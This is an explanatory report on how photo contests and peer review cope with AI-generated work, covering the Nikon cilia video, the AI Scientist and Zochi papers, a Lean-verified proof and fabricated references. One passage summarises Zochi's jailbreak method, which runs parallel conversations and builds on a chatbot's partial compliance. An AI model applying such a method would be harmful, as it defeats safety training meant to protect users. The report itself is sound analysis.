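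The photographer may not have used AI. The contest also bans composites, replaced skies and the removal of natural elements, and it has not said which rule, if any, the picture broke besides the requirement for a valid file. Its director, Will Nicholls, explained that someone can edit an image and export it with a raw file extension, and that the file may then behave like an unprocessed original. He did not publicly say that this photographer had done so.

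A file extension doesn't prove how a file was made, so a check based mainly on format is easy to fool. A more thorough analyst would test whether the noise varies with brightness as it should and whether the sensor's faint pattern matches other pictures from that camera. The analyst could also ask for the frames taken just before and after. World Press Photo requires those frames with a JPEG but not with a RAW file, which made sense when RAW files were hard to fake. If fakes are becoming more common, as Nicholls suggests, the contest should probably ask everyone for those frames.

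### Content credentials

Content credentials are an attempt to make an original file much harder to forge. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. On a camera that supports it, the process has four steps:

1. The camera calculates a fingerprint of the picture, called a hash, which is a number of fixed length that depends on every bit of the data. With a 256-bit hash, altering one pixel changes about half of the 256 bits, and the chance that a given different picture has the same hash is about one in 2<sup>256</sup>.
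2. The camera attaches the hash to details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the whole record with a secret key stored inside the device. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. A certificate from a recognised authority links the public key to the manufacturer.
3. When the photographer edits the picture, participating software adds a record of the changes, such as a crop or an object generated with AI. It calculates a new hash, links the new record to the old one and signs it with its own key.
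4. The contest opens the file in a checking tool. The tool recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and looks up whether the certificates come from a trusted source and are still valid.

If someone changes the picture in a program that doesn't support these records, the hash no longer matches the picture and the tool reports a problem. From an intact record, an organiser can see, for example, which camera model took the picture and that the photographer then cropped it, without needing an expert to study the image noise.

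Credentials are easy to remove, which is their biggest practical weakness. Screenshots don't preserve them, and many programs and websites strip them from files. Many cameras never add them. A missing record is therefore almost no evidence of AI use, and a contest that required credentials would exclude many honest photographers. World Press Photo's list of acceptable originals for 2026 doesn't include credentials.

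A valid signature can also mislead people who don't read the record behind it. It shows who signed a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. Someone could open an AI-generated picture that has no credentials in ordinary editing software, save it and get a valid signature on a record that begins with the editing. An organiser needs to check that the record goes back to a camera and has no missing steps.

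Camera signatures can also be misleading. If an attacker extracts a camera's secret key or finds a fault that makes the camera sign a picture it didn't take, forged pictures will pass verification. The manufacturer can then cancel the certificates, but this also casts doubt on genuine pictures signed with them. A camera will also sign a photograph of an AI-generated image on a screen. Credentials therefore solve much of the problem of fake RAW files, but contests still need someone to check whether the scene existed. LCE Group's *AI Policy v1* (2026), written for a photography competition, sensibly starts from the principle that no single method can determine an image's origin with absolute certainty.

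### Early cases, 2022 to 2024

An image made with the AI generator Midjourney won a category of the Colorado State Fair's art competition in 2022, and another AI-generated picture won a photography contest run by the Australian retailer digiDirect in 2023, according to TechSpot. The Colorado contest was for art, so there was no camera file to request. For a digital painting, the nearest equivalent is a working file with separate layers, or drawing live, as some illustrators do to settle disputes.

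Boris Eldagsen declined the 2023 Sony award for his AI-generated portrait of two women. The portrait would have failed a RAW check because no camera had taken it. According to PetaPixel's *Photo Contests are Woefully Unprepared for AI*, the contest's rules required entrants to be the "sole owner and author" of their work but didn't mention AI.

The same article describes a dispute that spring over the Fine Art Photography Awards. Critics pointed to oddly shaped irises and a hand with four fingers in the winning portraits, and some demanded the RAW files. The photographer replied that she had made the portraits by combining her own photographs. The organisers let the award stand, saying the results did not break their rules, but announced that future winners might have to supply RAW files if there was doubt. Composites are a common and legitimate form of art photography, and checking one means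 matching each part to a different original.

Miles Astray's real photograph of a flamingo fooled the judges of the 1839 Awards' AI category in 2024. The bird was scratching its belly, so its head and neck were hidden and it looked like a pink ball on legs. Scientific American's *How This Real Image Won an AI Photo Competition* reports that the picture also won the public vote. The organisers disqualified it after Astray revealed that it was real, but praised his message.

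Astray said the judges were not to blame because they had no reason to expect a real photograph in that category. That is fair, and the Sony judges had the same excuse in 2023. The excuse is much weaker in 2026, when every photography jury has reason to expect AI images.

### Hohhot and Maryland

The Hohhot picture of three sanitation workers won first prize in the third of the contest's two-monthly rounds for 2025, 徐 reports, but the organiser did not confirm until July 2026 that it was AI-generated. The city federation withdrew the award, suspended the whole contest and said it would deal with those responsible, according to Global Times.

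Li Yunkai, the lawyer whom 徐 interviewed, argues that organisers have a duty to check entries but can't be expected to recognise every AI work. He says they shouldn't normally be liable for an occasional miss if they have made a reasonable effort. The Hohhot check seems to fall short of that standard, because the lettering on the vests was gibberish. 徐 also describes another photography contest that requires original files from shortlisted entrants and excludes anyone without them from the final judging. Under such a rule, the Hohhot entrant would have had to forge a camera file or withdraw.

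The dispute at the Maryland State Fair that summer was more about the rules than about detection. An AI-altered picture of a ram won first place in a special category called "Neon Lights", which allowed entrants to "embellish" their pictures. *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest* (Bensimon, 2026) reports that the result caused a backlash and prompted new rules on generative AI.

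A RAW file would have been little help there. It could show how much the winner had changed the original photograph, but the category invited such changes. Those who felt cheated may have assumed that "embellished" meant by hand, but an entrant could reasonably have read it to include AI. The organisers were right to change the rules, but the outcry alone is no reason to call the winner dishonest.

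### The cilia video

Nikon Small World in Motion is a contest for films taken through a light microscope. Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the 2026 contest. The winning film's caption said it showed cilia, the tiny hairs that line the airways, beating abnormally in a child with the rare disease primary ciliary dyskinesia (PCD).

Robert Hirst, who has diagnosed PCD at Leicester for 20 years, challenged the video on LinkedIn. He told *The Scientist* that the cilia "look nothing like those from PCD patients" (Khedkar, 2026, *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy*). Other researchers objected to the structure of the cells and the size of the cilia relative to the apparent nuclei. One complained that structures "pop in and out of existence", TechSpot reports.

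A doctoral student, Ian Donovan, also said that the source image seemed to contain a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. If he was right, the watermark would be strong evidence that an AI image tool had generated or edited the picture. It would be weaker evidence that the picture was not based on a real recording, since such tools may also mark photographs that people edit with them.

Xu admitted in a LinkedIn post, which he later deleted, that he had used AI. He said he had used it only to distinguish and visualise features in a reconstructed greyscale recording, and that AI had not generated the video, the cilia or their movement. bdnews24.com's *Nikon disqualifies scientific photography contest winner over generative AI use* (2026) reports that he believed he had followed the rules and that he cooperated with the investigation.

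Nikon initially agreed with him. It said he had complied with the rules because he had used AI to enhance microscope data and not "for image generation from scratch". After more criticism, it changed the caption to call the video a rendition and began a further review.

On 8 October, Pleasantine Mill (2026) published *Please sign and share*, an appeal on behalf of scientists, doctors and patient groups for signatures to an open letter about an award-winning video in a Nikon contest. Mill wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the video was made wholly or largely with generative AI. The group wanted Nikon to release the original greyscale recording, which no outsider had been able to examine after three weeks, and to withdraw the award if the recording didn't support the video. The contest's rules already banned AI-generated videos and let Nikon request the original.

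The next day Nikon Small World announced that the video "did not comply with the competition rules regarding generative AI" and gave first place to a film of a roundworm and a single-celled organism. It said the decision was not a judgement of Xu's intent or scientific work, and that it would revisit its rules and procedures. A spokesperson told Khedkar that the company couldn't give details of its checks. Nikon didn't say in the announcement how much of the video was made with AI, so its finding is narrower than the critics' allegation.

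Hirst and the other specialists succeeded where the jury had failed, partly because they compared the video with what diseased airways look like. They could therefore object to it whatever tool had made it. People in recognition experiments look for signs of AI instead, and they are often poor at it. According to Nikon Small World's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the contest uses four or five judges with varied expertise in imaging, science and science communication, while Nikon staff check compliance with the rules. No panel of that size can include a specialist in every tissue and organism, but Nikon could send each of the top five videos to an outside specialist before announcing the results, which would cost very little.

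The original recording would have been even more useful. An analyst could have compared it with the winning video frame by frame to see whether each cilium appeared in both. The comparison could also have shown whether the regions beneath the cilia, which Xu said he had rendered, matched anything the microscope had recorded.

### Where editing becomes generation

Nikon's first ruling relied on a distinction between enhancing a real recording and generating one from scratch. That distinction allows too much use of AI. Someone could start from a blurry recording of a few cells and have AI invent every visible detail, and the result would still not be "from scratch".

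World Press Photo is stricter and asks whether the tool adds information that the camera didn't capture or removes information that it did. Its *What counts as manipulation* bans generated images and generative fill, in which AI paints new content into part of a picture. It permits limited use of AI tools that reduce noise, adjust colour and contrast or select an object for local adjustment, but bans AI enlargement, including Adobe's Super Resolution. Doubling a picture's width and height quadruples its pixels, so software has to estimate the equivalent of three pixels in every four.

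This test is better, but it doesn't give a sharp line. An AI noise-reduction tool also estimates what the camera would have recorded in better light, and at strong settings it can invent the texture of skin or feathers. World Press Photo allows such tools only "up to a certain extent", which the organisers and the jury decide. Photographers can't know in advance exactly where the limit is, although a numerical limit would probably be arbitrary.

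Phones make it harder to distinguish an original picture from a processed one, because many of them merge several exposures before the owner sees a picture. World Press Photo's *2026 Contest Judging Procedures* accept phone pictures only in the standard shooting mode and exclude HDR (which combines exposures to capture both bright and dark areas), portrait mode and panoramas. Even in standard mode, a phone's software may process a picture heavily, so the "original" file is a less direct record than a RAW file from a conventional camera.

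In 2023 World Press Photo announced that it would allow generative AI in its Open Format category, which is for experimental storytelling, provided that photographs remained central and entrants declared its use. It reversed the decision after photojournalists objected, as RightsTech's *The World Press Photo Contest updates rules to exclude AI images* (2023) reports. The plan was reasonable for a category that already allowed drawings and text over pictures. But the contest's reputation depends on viewers believing what they see, and many people who saw a winning picture online would never have read the declaration.

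Other contests set different limits on editing. The Nikon Photo Contest, which is separate from Small World, prohibits AI-generated work but lets people use AI to edit pictures they have taken. Garden Media Guild's *Photographic competition technical requirements* allow AI tools to remove small distractions, which World Press Photo would treat as manipulation even if the photographer did it by hand. Neither approach is wrong, because removing a stray hosepipe from a picture of a garden misleads nobody about anything important, but removing a bystander from a news photograph might.

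| Contest | AI and editing | Who must supply an original |
|---|---|---|
| World Press Photo | Limited enhancement; no added or removed content | Everyone in the later rounds |
| Bird Photographer of the Year | No AI-generated images or composites | Everyone shortlisted |
| Nikon Small World | No AI-generated images or videos | Anyone Nikon chooses to ask |
| Garden Media Guild | AI editing tools allowed, including for small removals | Anyone the judges suspect |

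Nikon Small World's *Photomicrography Competition* rules apply the same ban and the same optional check to still images.

### Before or after the announcement

A contest that requests original files only when judges are suspicious will miss the AI-generated pictures they don't suspect. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people who enter AI-generated pictures couldn't produce a convincing original, and that judges would suspect 20% of those pictures. A contest that asks every finalist for the file would catch 90% of the AI-generated finalists. One that asks only when the judges are suspicious would catch 18%. The file check is equally good in both contests, but the second still depends on the visual judgment that the check was meant to replace.

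World Press Photo compares the files during judging and checks the facts before it announces the winners, so the jury can choose another picture without embarrassing anyone in public. If the analysts find that someone added or removed content, the organisers exclude the picture. If they find heavy changes to colour or tone, the jury decides.

Entrants have 24 hours to answer technical questions, and they learn the decision only after the contest has announced the winners. A photographer who was travelling, or who sent the wrong file by mistake, may therefore lose a prize without a proper chance to reply. In 2016 several disqualified photographers said they had sent the wrong files. Giving entrants a few more days and a provisional decision would reduce that risk.

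AI submissions do more damage when they are discovered late. By the time Nikon reversed its decision, news organisations around the world had shared the video as footage of a sick child's airway, and moving the other films up a place couldn't undo that coverage. Mill's appeal complained of harm to public understanding of a rare disease and unfairness to hundreds of entrants with real footage.

Contests that check original files early still need a procedure for later allegations, because a false original can pass the check, as happened in the bird contest. World Press Photo's procedure for late allegations requires a written statement with supporting evidence. If the case needs investigating, an independent team reports to a panel of the foundation's executive director, two jury chairs and a specialist lawyer. The panel decides the case if it is unanimous, and otherwise the executive director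 decides. The foundation then publishes a statement on the investigation and the decision.

Bird Photographer of the Year's silence may be legally prudent, but it leaves the photographer suspected of anything from compositing to inventing the whole picture. Contests could avoid this with entry rules that allow organisers to publish the reason for a disqualification.

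## AI-written research sent to expert reviewers

Peer review relies on the same kind of specialist knowledge that exposed the Nikon video, so in principle it should stop a bad AI-generated paper even if no reviewer can tell that AI wrote it. In 2025, two companies submitted papers by their AI systems to leading computer-science conferences, and one paper from each company satisfied the reviewers.

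### The AI Scientist at a workshop

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that uses several language models to take a research project from idea to finished paper. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with university researchers. Given a broad topic, the system proposes hypotheses, searches the literature and discards ideas that seem too similar to existing work. It then writes code for an experiment, runs it and develops the most promising versions. Finally, it writes the paper from its own notes and graphs.

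The researchers submitted three of these papers to a workshop on the limits of deep learning at ICLR 2025. The conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers had agreed to the test, and a university ethics board had approved it. The workshop's reviewers scored 43 papers. They knew that some were AI-generated but not which ones, and they were not asked to guess.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 "accept". Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted. The researchers withdrew the successful paper, as planned regardless of the outcome, because scientists had not yet agreed on how to treat fully automated research. The organisers therefore never made the final decision that normally follows the reviews. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific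 Publication* (2025) notes that they could in theory have rejected the paper. According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

The standard was fairly low. Workshop papers usually present preliminary findings, and this workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. The workshop accepted one of the AI Scientist's three papers. Three ordinary submissions would average about two acceptances but would get one or none about 22% of the time, so the test is too small to show that the system's papers were below the workshop's average. The researchers reviewed the three papers themselves and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference.

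People also helped by choosing what to submit. The researchers filtered the system's output at each stage and picked papers that suited the workshop, had correct formatting and used code that ran and did what the paper described. They did not edit the papers. A dishonest submitter could select just as carefully, so this is a fair test of the reviewers. But the success rate of one in three is weak evidence about the quality of the system's typical paper.

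Luck matters too, because reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept. Lu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which separate groups of reviewers judged the same papers. Their figures imply that one group rejected about half of what the other accepted. Someone could therefore get some borderline papers accepted just by submitting enough of them.

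The successful paper reported a negative result. The AI Scientist had tried a new way of training neural networks to combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways, and the method hadn't worked. That suited the workshop, which collects promising ideas that failed. But negative results are hard to review, because a coding mistake can make a good idea look like a bad one. Lu and colleagues say that implementing the main idea incorrectly is one of the system's common faults. They had checked the code before submitting, but a reviewer who read only the paper couldn't have ruled out such a mistake.

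Sakana AI later published its own reviews of the three papers. In one place, the AI Scientist had credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber that introduced it. This error is harder to catch than a fabricated reference because the cited work exists, so a reviewer has to know the history of the field or read the source. Lu and colleagues also mention naive ideas, weak methods, experimental errors and duplicated figures. Sakana AI now watermarks all the system's papers so that readers can tell they are AI-generated.

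### Zochi at a main conference

In 2025 the company Intology announced that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had accepted a paper by its AI system, Zochi. The paper describes a method of "jailbreaking" chatbots, or getting them to produce what their safety training is supposed to prevent. The method tries many lines of conversation at once and builds on any reply in which the chatbot partly complies. An earlier version of the paper had appeared at an ICLR workshop.

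The main ACL conference is much more selective than the workshop that reviewed the AI Scientist's papers. ACL (2025) reports in its proceedings that it received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about one in five. Intology says the paper's final score of 4 from the senior reviewer, who weighs the individual reviews, put it in the top 8.2%.

Intology's claim that Zochi is the first AI system to "independently" pass peer review at a top conference seems too strong, given what its staff did. They made the figures, formatted citations and corrected small errors. They also reviewed the paper several times and checked all the results and code before submitting it. But they gave Zochi only the general subject, and by Intology's account Zochi chose the research question, designed the method, ran the experiments and wrote the text.

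People also wrote the rebuttal, the reply to the reviewers' criticisms, without Zochi's help. A good rebuttal can change a reviewer's mind, so the final score may partly reflect how well Intology's researchers defended the work. The paper still fits this report's definition of AI-generated, but it got much more human help than the AI Scientist's papers did.

Intology's announcement does not make clear whether the reviewers or the organisers knew that AI had written the paper. The company recommends naming AI systems in a paper's acknowledgements. Authors normally leave these out of a paper under anonymous review, so reviewers would usually not see this disclosure, though readers of the published paper would.

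If the reviewers didn't know that AI had written the paper, this case resembles an undetected AI submission more closely than the AI Scientist test does. But it isn't evidence that they accepted bad work, because Intology's researchers had checked the results and the paper may well have deserved acceptance. Testing whether reviewers can protect a conference from bad AI papers would require giving them papers with known flaws.

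### How many planted errors reviewers find

Medical researchers ran experiments of this kind long before AI could write papers. In the largest, which *Keep calm and carry on* summarises, researchers added nine major and five minor errors to three articles that a journal had already accepted. They sent the articles to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each article, and on average they found only about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors.

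*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an experiment in which researchers sent reviewers an invented manuscript with deliberate mistakes. Sixty-eight percent of the reviewers did not notice that its results failed to support its conclusions. That is a worse failure than missing a statistical slip, because checking whether the results support the conclusions is one of a reviewer's main tasks.

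These figures probably understate somewhat how good reviewers are. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the rest, and an editor needs only one good reason to reject a paper. Journals also use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had an independent one-in-three chance of spotting any given error, the chance that all three would miss it would be (2/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 30%. Together they would catch about six of the nine major errors. The true number would be lower, because reviewers probably overlook many of the same things.

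The *BMJ* reviewers also varied a lot in how many errors they found. For the article with the lowest average, 2.58 errors per reviewer, the standard deviation was 1.9. It would have been at most about 1.4 if every reviewer had been equally likely to find any given error. Some reviewers were therefore much more thorough or skilled than others, and an editor who knows which ones can catch more errors than the average suggests.

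Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

Reviewers also missed most of the errors planted in human papers, so missed flaws in an AI-generated paper don't show that AI has defeated peer review. AI could still make the problem worse by increasing the number of papers or making errors harder to see. Human authors who don't understand their subject often write badly about it, which alerts the reviewer, but a language model can describe a flawed experiment in fluent, confident prose. An experiment could measure how much this matters by planting the same errors in human-written and AI-written papers.

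### Borrowed methods and faulty experiments

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language technology to presume plagiarism in 50 AI-written research documents and search for the sources. The documents were 36 new research proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four proposals that other researchers had published as good examples of AI work, and ten papers by the first version of the AI Scientist.

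The experts rated each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches existing work step by step). A score of 4 meant that the document took a significant part of its method from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5. The authors confirmed the score for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure rises to 36% if it includes cases in which the authors didn't reply. Three of the AI Scientist's ten papers were among the confirmed cases.

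In an earlier study, by contrast, experts had rated the ideas in AI proposals as more novel than those in human ones. Si and colleagues ran that study in 2024 and developed the method that Gupta and Pruthi used to generate the new proposals. Two of the four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples were among the 12 confirmed cases.

The experts' instructions probably explain much of the difference. A reviewer who rates novelty will tend to see an unfamiliar method as new, while one who presumes copying will look for the original. Ordinary reviewers could do that too, but it takes a lot of work, and most papers would turn out not to be copied.

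The reviewers could not rely on software to detect copying. The program that generated the proposals compared each one with the ten most similar papers it found and discarded close matches, but this removed only about 1% of them. Every document that scored 5 had passed such a check. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 existing papers as new proposals, and found that automated tools were inadequate for catching them. These tools included the commercial service Turnitin, which was tested on a smaller sample. Tools that match text are of little use when the AI has copied a method but described it in new sentences.

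With only 50 documents, the study's 24% rate is compatible with anything from about 14% to 37%. The experts examined no human proposals under the same instructions, so the study can't show that AI borrows more than people do. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers may also have been quick to recognise their own ideas in somebody else's work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so newer models may borrow more or less. The result is still good evidence that experts who read only for quality can miss copied methods.

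Faulty experiments are harder to find than copied methods because the evidence may not be in the paper. The AI Scientist marks an experiment as faulty if its code crashes or if a model that examines the graphs finds a problem, such as a missing label. Code can pass both tests and still measure the wrong thing. Another model criticises the code, but Lu and colleagues still found experimental errors. To catch one, a reviewer might have to read the code or rerun the experiment, which takes far longer than reading the paper.

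### Checking a proof by computer

A mathematical proof contains everything needed to check the result. A reader can in principle confirm each step without trusting the author or repeating an experiment, although checking a long proof can take experts months or years. Software can now do much of this checking.

The best-known program of this kind is Lean, a language in which a person or an AI writes out a theorem and its proof in complete logical detail. To prove on paper that the sum of two even numbers is even, it is enough to write 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). In Lean, the proof must also contain the definition of "even" and the rule of arithmetic that allows the step, though software can fill in much of this. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. It does this without any information about who wrote the proof.

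In December 2026 this mattered for the invariant subspace problem, a famous question about infinite-dimensional spaces. A linear operator is a rule *T* that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if *T* sends every point in it to a point that is also in it. In a finite-dimensional complex space, *T* always multiplies some nonzero vector *v* by a number, so the line through *v* is invariant. The standard infinite-dimensional space, ℓ², consists of the infinite sequences of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on ℓ² (one that stretches no vector by more than some fixed factor) also has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A closed subspace includes the limit of every convergent sequence of its points.

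Experts had made mistakes on this problem before. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in January 2013 that the answer was yes. Within days somebody found a gap, and Gallardo and Cowen withdrew the paper when they couldn't close it. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped settle the problem for a wider class of spaces in the 1980s, posted another proof that the answer was yes. More than three years later, specialists still had not validated it.

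On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", that proves the answer to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces is no. It constructs an operator on ℓ² whose only closed invariant subspaces are zero and the whole space. An internal research model had found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the writing. The company also published a complete version of the proof in Lean.

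Four days later, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), from the little-known auditing project Go Check Yourself, reported that three separate checking programs had accepted the Lean proof after it was rebuilt from its source files. The auditors also tested one of the checkers by leaving out an axiom that the proof needs, and it rejected the altered version. They planted only one error, but such a checker verifies every step of a proof, while the *BMJ* reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

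With the Lean proof, readers don't have to decide whether to trust Claude or whether five pages of fluent mathematics hide a gap. Hidden gaps were a reasonable worry about AI proofs. In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible-sounding filler, partly because a model has no reputation to lose. If a model writes such filler in Lean, the kernel will reject it.

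### What Lean leaves to people

Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to make sure it is the statement they meant. Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes that, by Anthropic's own account, no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper.

Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. If the word "closed" were missing from the invariant subspace problem, the answer would easily be yes. For any nonzero vector *x*, the finite linear combinations of *x*, *Tx*, *T*<sup>2</sup>*x* and so on form an invariant subspace, which can't be all of ℓ² because ℓ² is too large to build this way from a countable list of vectors. A Lean proof of that statement would be valid but would not help settle the real problem. Likewise, if the formal statement allowed any Banach space instead of requiring a Hilbert space such as ℓ², a counterexample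 would only repeat what Enflo and Charles Read showed in the 1980s.

Go Check Yourself looked for both mistakes. The auditors traced each term in the formal statement back to its definition and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert space, bounded operators and closed subspaces. When they removed the requirement that the subspaces be closed, the proof failed, as it should. This kind of check takes expertise, but much less than checking the whole proof, because the statement is a few lines long and Anthropic's Lean files are 3,753 lines long.

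The task is even easier if other people have already examined the statement. When Anthropic had Claude write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Someone still had to write the library's version correctly, but any user can inspect it, and its author had no stake in Claude's proof.

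The Lean proof of the invariant subspace result also differs slightly from the paper. Both build the operator as a limit of simpler ones, but the paper uses a stronger kind of limit, and one estimate in the Lean proof has an extra factor of two. Neither difference casts doubt on the theorem, because Lean has checked it in full, but human readers still have to check the paper's exact argument.

Proof-checking software can have faults. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in one such program, Lean, that made a very short "proof" of the theorem look verified. In one extreme case, Lean's logical definition of an operation on text gave an empty result, while the compiled program gave the whole text. Together, the results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement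 can be proved.

The false proof worked only because its author had allowed Lean to trust the compiled program's answer, not because of a fault in the kernel. That permission showed up as an extra axiom in the list that Lean prints on request. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days. Anthropic's proof of the invariant subspace result uses a later version of Lean, and Go Check Yourself found only the three standard axioms in it. A similar trick could still fool a reader who relies on a green tick without looking at the axioms.

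A checked proof may also leave people with little understanding of why the result is true. By one definition quoted in Fortune, understanding a result means making it "fit in your brain", so that you could reconstruct it from the main idea. People may understand this result fairly quickly, because the paper is short and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step explanation of the construction. A proof that existed only as millions of lines of Lean would be just as certain but much harder to learn from.

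As of 6 December, a journal had not finished reviewing Anthropic's paper. Its referees can spend less time looking for gaps and more on whether the explanation is clear and gives proper credit. Lean cannot check credit, because a copied proof passes as easily as an original one. The paper acknowledges that its construction draws partly on an October result by OpenAI on a related problem, which Claude had read while working on the proof. Without that acknowledgement, Lean's kernel would still have accepted the theorem, and a referee would have had to spot the influence.

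## Undeclared AI text in journals and conferences

Anthropic credited its proof to Claude and gave readers a way to check it by computer. But most papers with AI text reach journals under human names, often without mentioning AI, and the reference list is one of the few parts that software can easily check. By the end of 2025, most new biomedical papers probably contained some text that AI had written or edited. Conferences and arXiv, the repository where scientists post papers before peer review, mostly tolerate this and mainly penalise authors who plainly didn't check the AI's output.

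### How much of the literature contains AI text

Researchers estimate the amount of undeclared AI text by counting words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or by running a detector over whole papers.

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) measured how often 379 words appeared in about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. The frequency of these words had jumped by 2024, and they included "delves" but also ordinary words such as "potential" and "these". For each word, the researchers fitted a straight line to its frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to estimate how common the word would have been without AI. By this estimate, 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would have contained "these", but 50% did.

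The gap of 17 percentage points understates AI use, because many AI-edited abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Let *q* be the share of all abstracts that contain the word, *h* the share expected in human writing, *a* the share in AI-assisted writing and *b* the share of abstracts that are AI-assisted. Then *q* = (1 − *b*)*h* + *ba*, so *b* = (*q* − *h*)/(*a* − *h*). Nobody can observe *a*, but it can't be more than 1, so *b* must be at least (*q* − *h*)/(1 − *h*). For "these", this minimum is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

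Counting papers that contain a single word gives a low minimum for the share of AI-assisted papers, because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain that word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers with at least one word from a larger set. If the set is well chosen, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of the words, so the minimum is close to the true share. In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the true share.

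An estimated 19% of full papers showed signs of AI writing or editing in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. These figures include papers in which AI polished only part of the text. In samples of equal length from that December, the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods. For 2025 as a whole, it was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest, so much of this AI use is probably help with English.

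Earlier estimates were much lower. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reviewed several and concluded that around 10% of papers published in 2024, perhaps slightly more, showed signs of AI. The difference is partly because some studies used the raw gap in word frequency, which is always too low. But the newer method assumes that human vocabulary would have kept following its old trend. Its estimate is too high if scientists have picked up words from chatbots, and too low if they now avoid "delves" for fear of suspicion. Still, the estimate fits a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, which Holzwarth and colleagues cite, in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI to help with writing.

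Word counts can't show whether AI helped with a particular paper. If 68% of abstracts are AI-assisted (the estimate for December 2025) and 33% of the human ones contain "these", then an abstract with the word has a 79% chance of being AI-assisted, and one without it has a 57% chance. An editor would learn very little from checking for the word. Larger sets of words don't solve the problem, because a set that flags nearly every AI-assisted paper will also flag many human ones.

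A detector does give a result for each paper, with the error rates already described. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that in one scan of submissions to ICLR 2026, 9% had more AI text than human text, while 61% were mostly or entirely human-written. These figures are consistent with the 89% for biomedicine. If authors wrote a paper themselves and had a chatbot polish the Discussion, it would count as AI-assisted under the word-count method, while a detector might reasonably class it as mostly human. The figures also come from different fields. Together, the two methods suggest that AI was used in most recent papers but wrote only a minority of them.

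### From leftover phrases to fabricated references

Readers could spot the best-known early cases without statistical analysis. In February 2024 the journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a picture of a rat with absurdly large genitals and nonsensical labels. The paper credited the image generator Midjourney, so its AI use was declared, but the journal still retracted it within days. The next month, readers noticed that a paper in Elsevier's *Surfaces and Interfaces* had an introduction beginning "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Elsevier later retracted that paper, citing undisclosed AI use among other problems.

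A leftover chatbot reply is strong evidence of AI text, since hardly anyone would write one themselves, but an author can find and delete it in seconds. Fabricated references are harder to remove because the author has to look up each entry, and they have become the main evidence that venues use.

Fabricated references are still rare but increasing quickly. ChatAI reports on a study of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found them in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. They are more common in computer science. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports a search of every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one fabricated reference, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025. Nature (2026), describing what appears to be the same study, puts the share of papers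 with a possible fabrication at about 0.3% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

### The NeurIPS and ICLR references

The most publicised findings came from GPTZero, which sells an AI detector and a reference checker. In December 2025 it reported 50 fabricated references in papers under review for ICLR 2026. Reviewers had rated some of the affected papers 8 out of 10, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).

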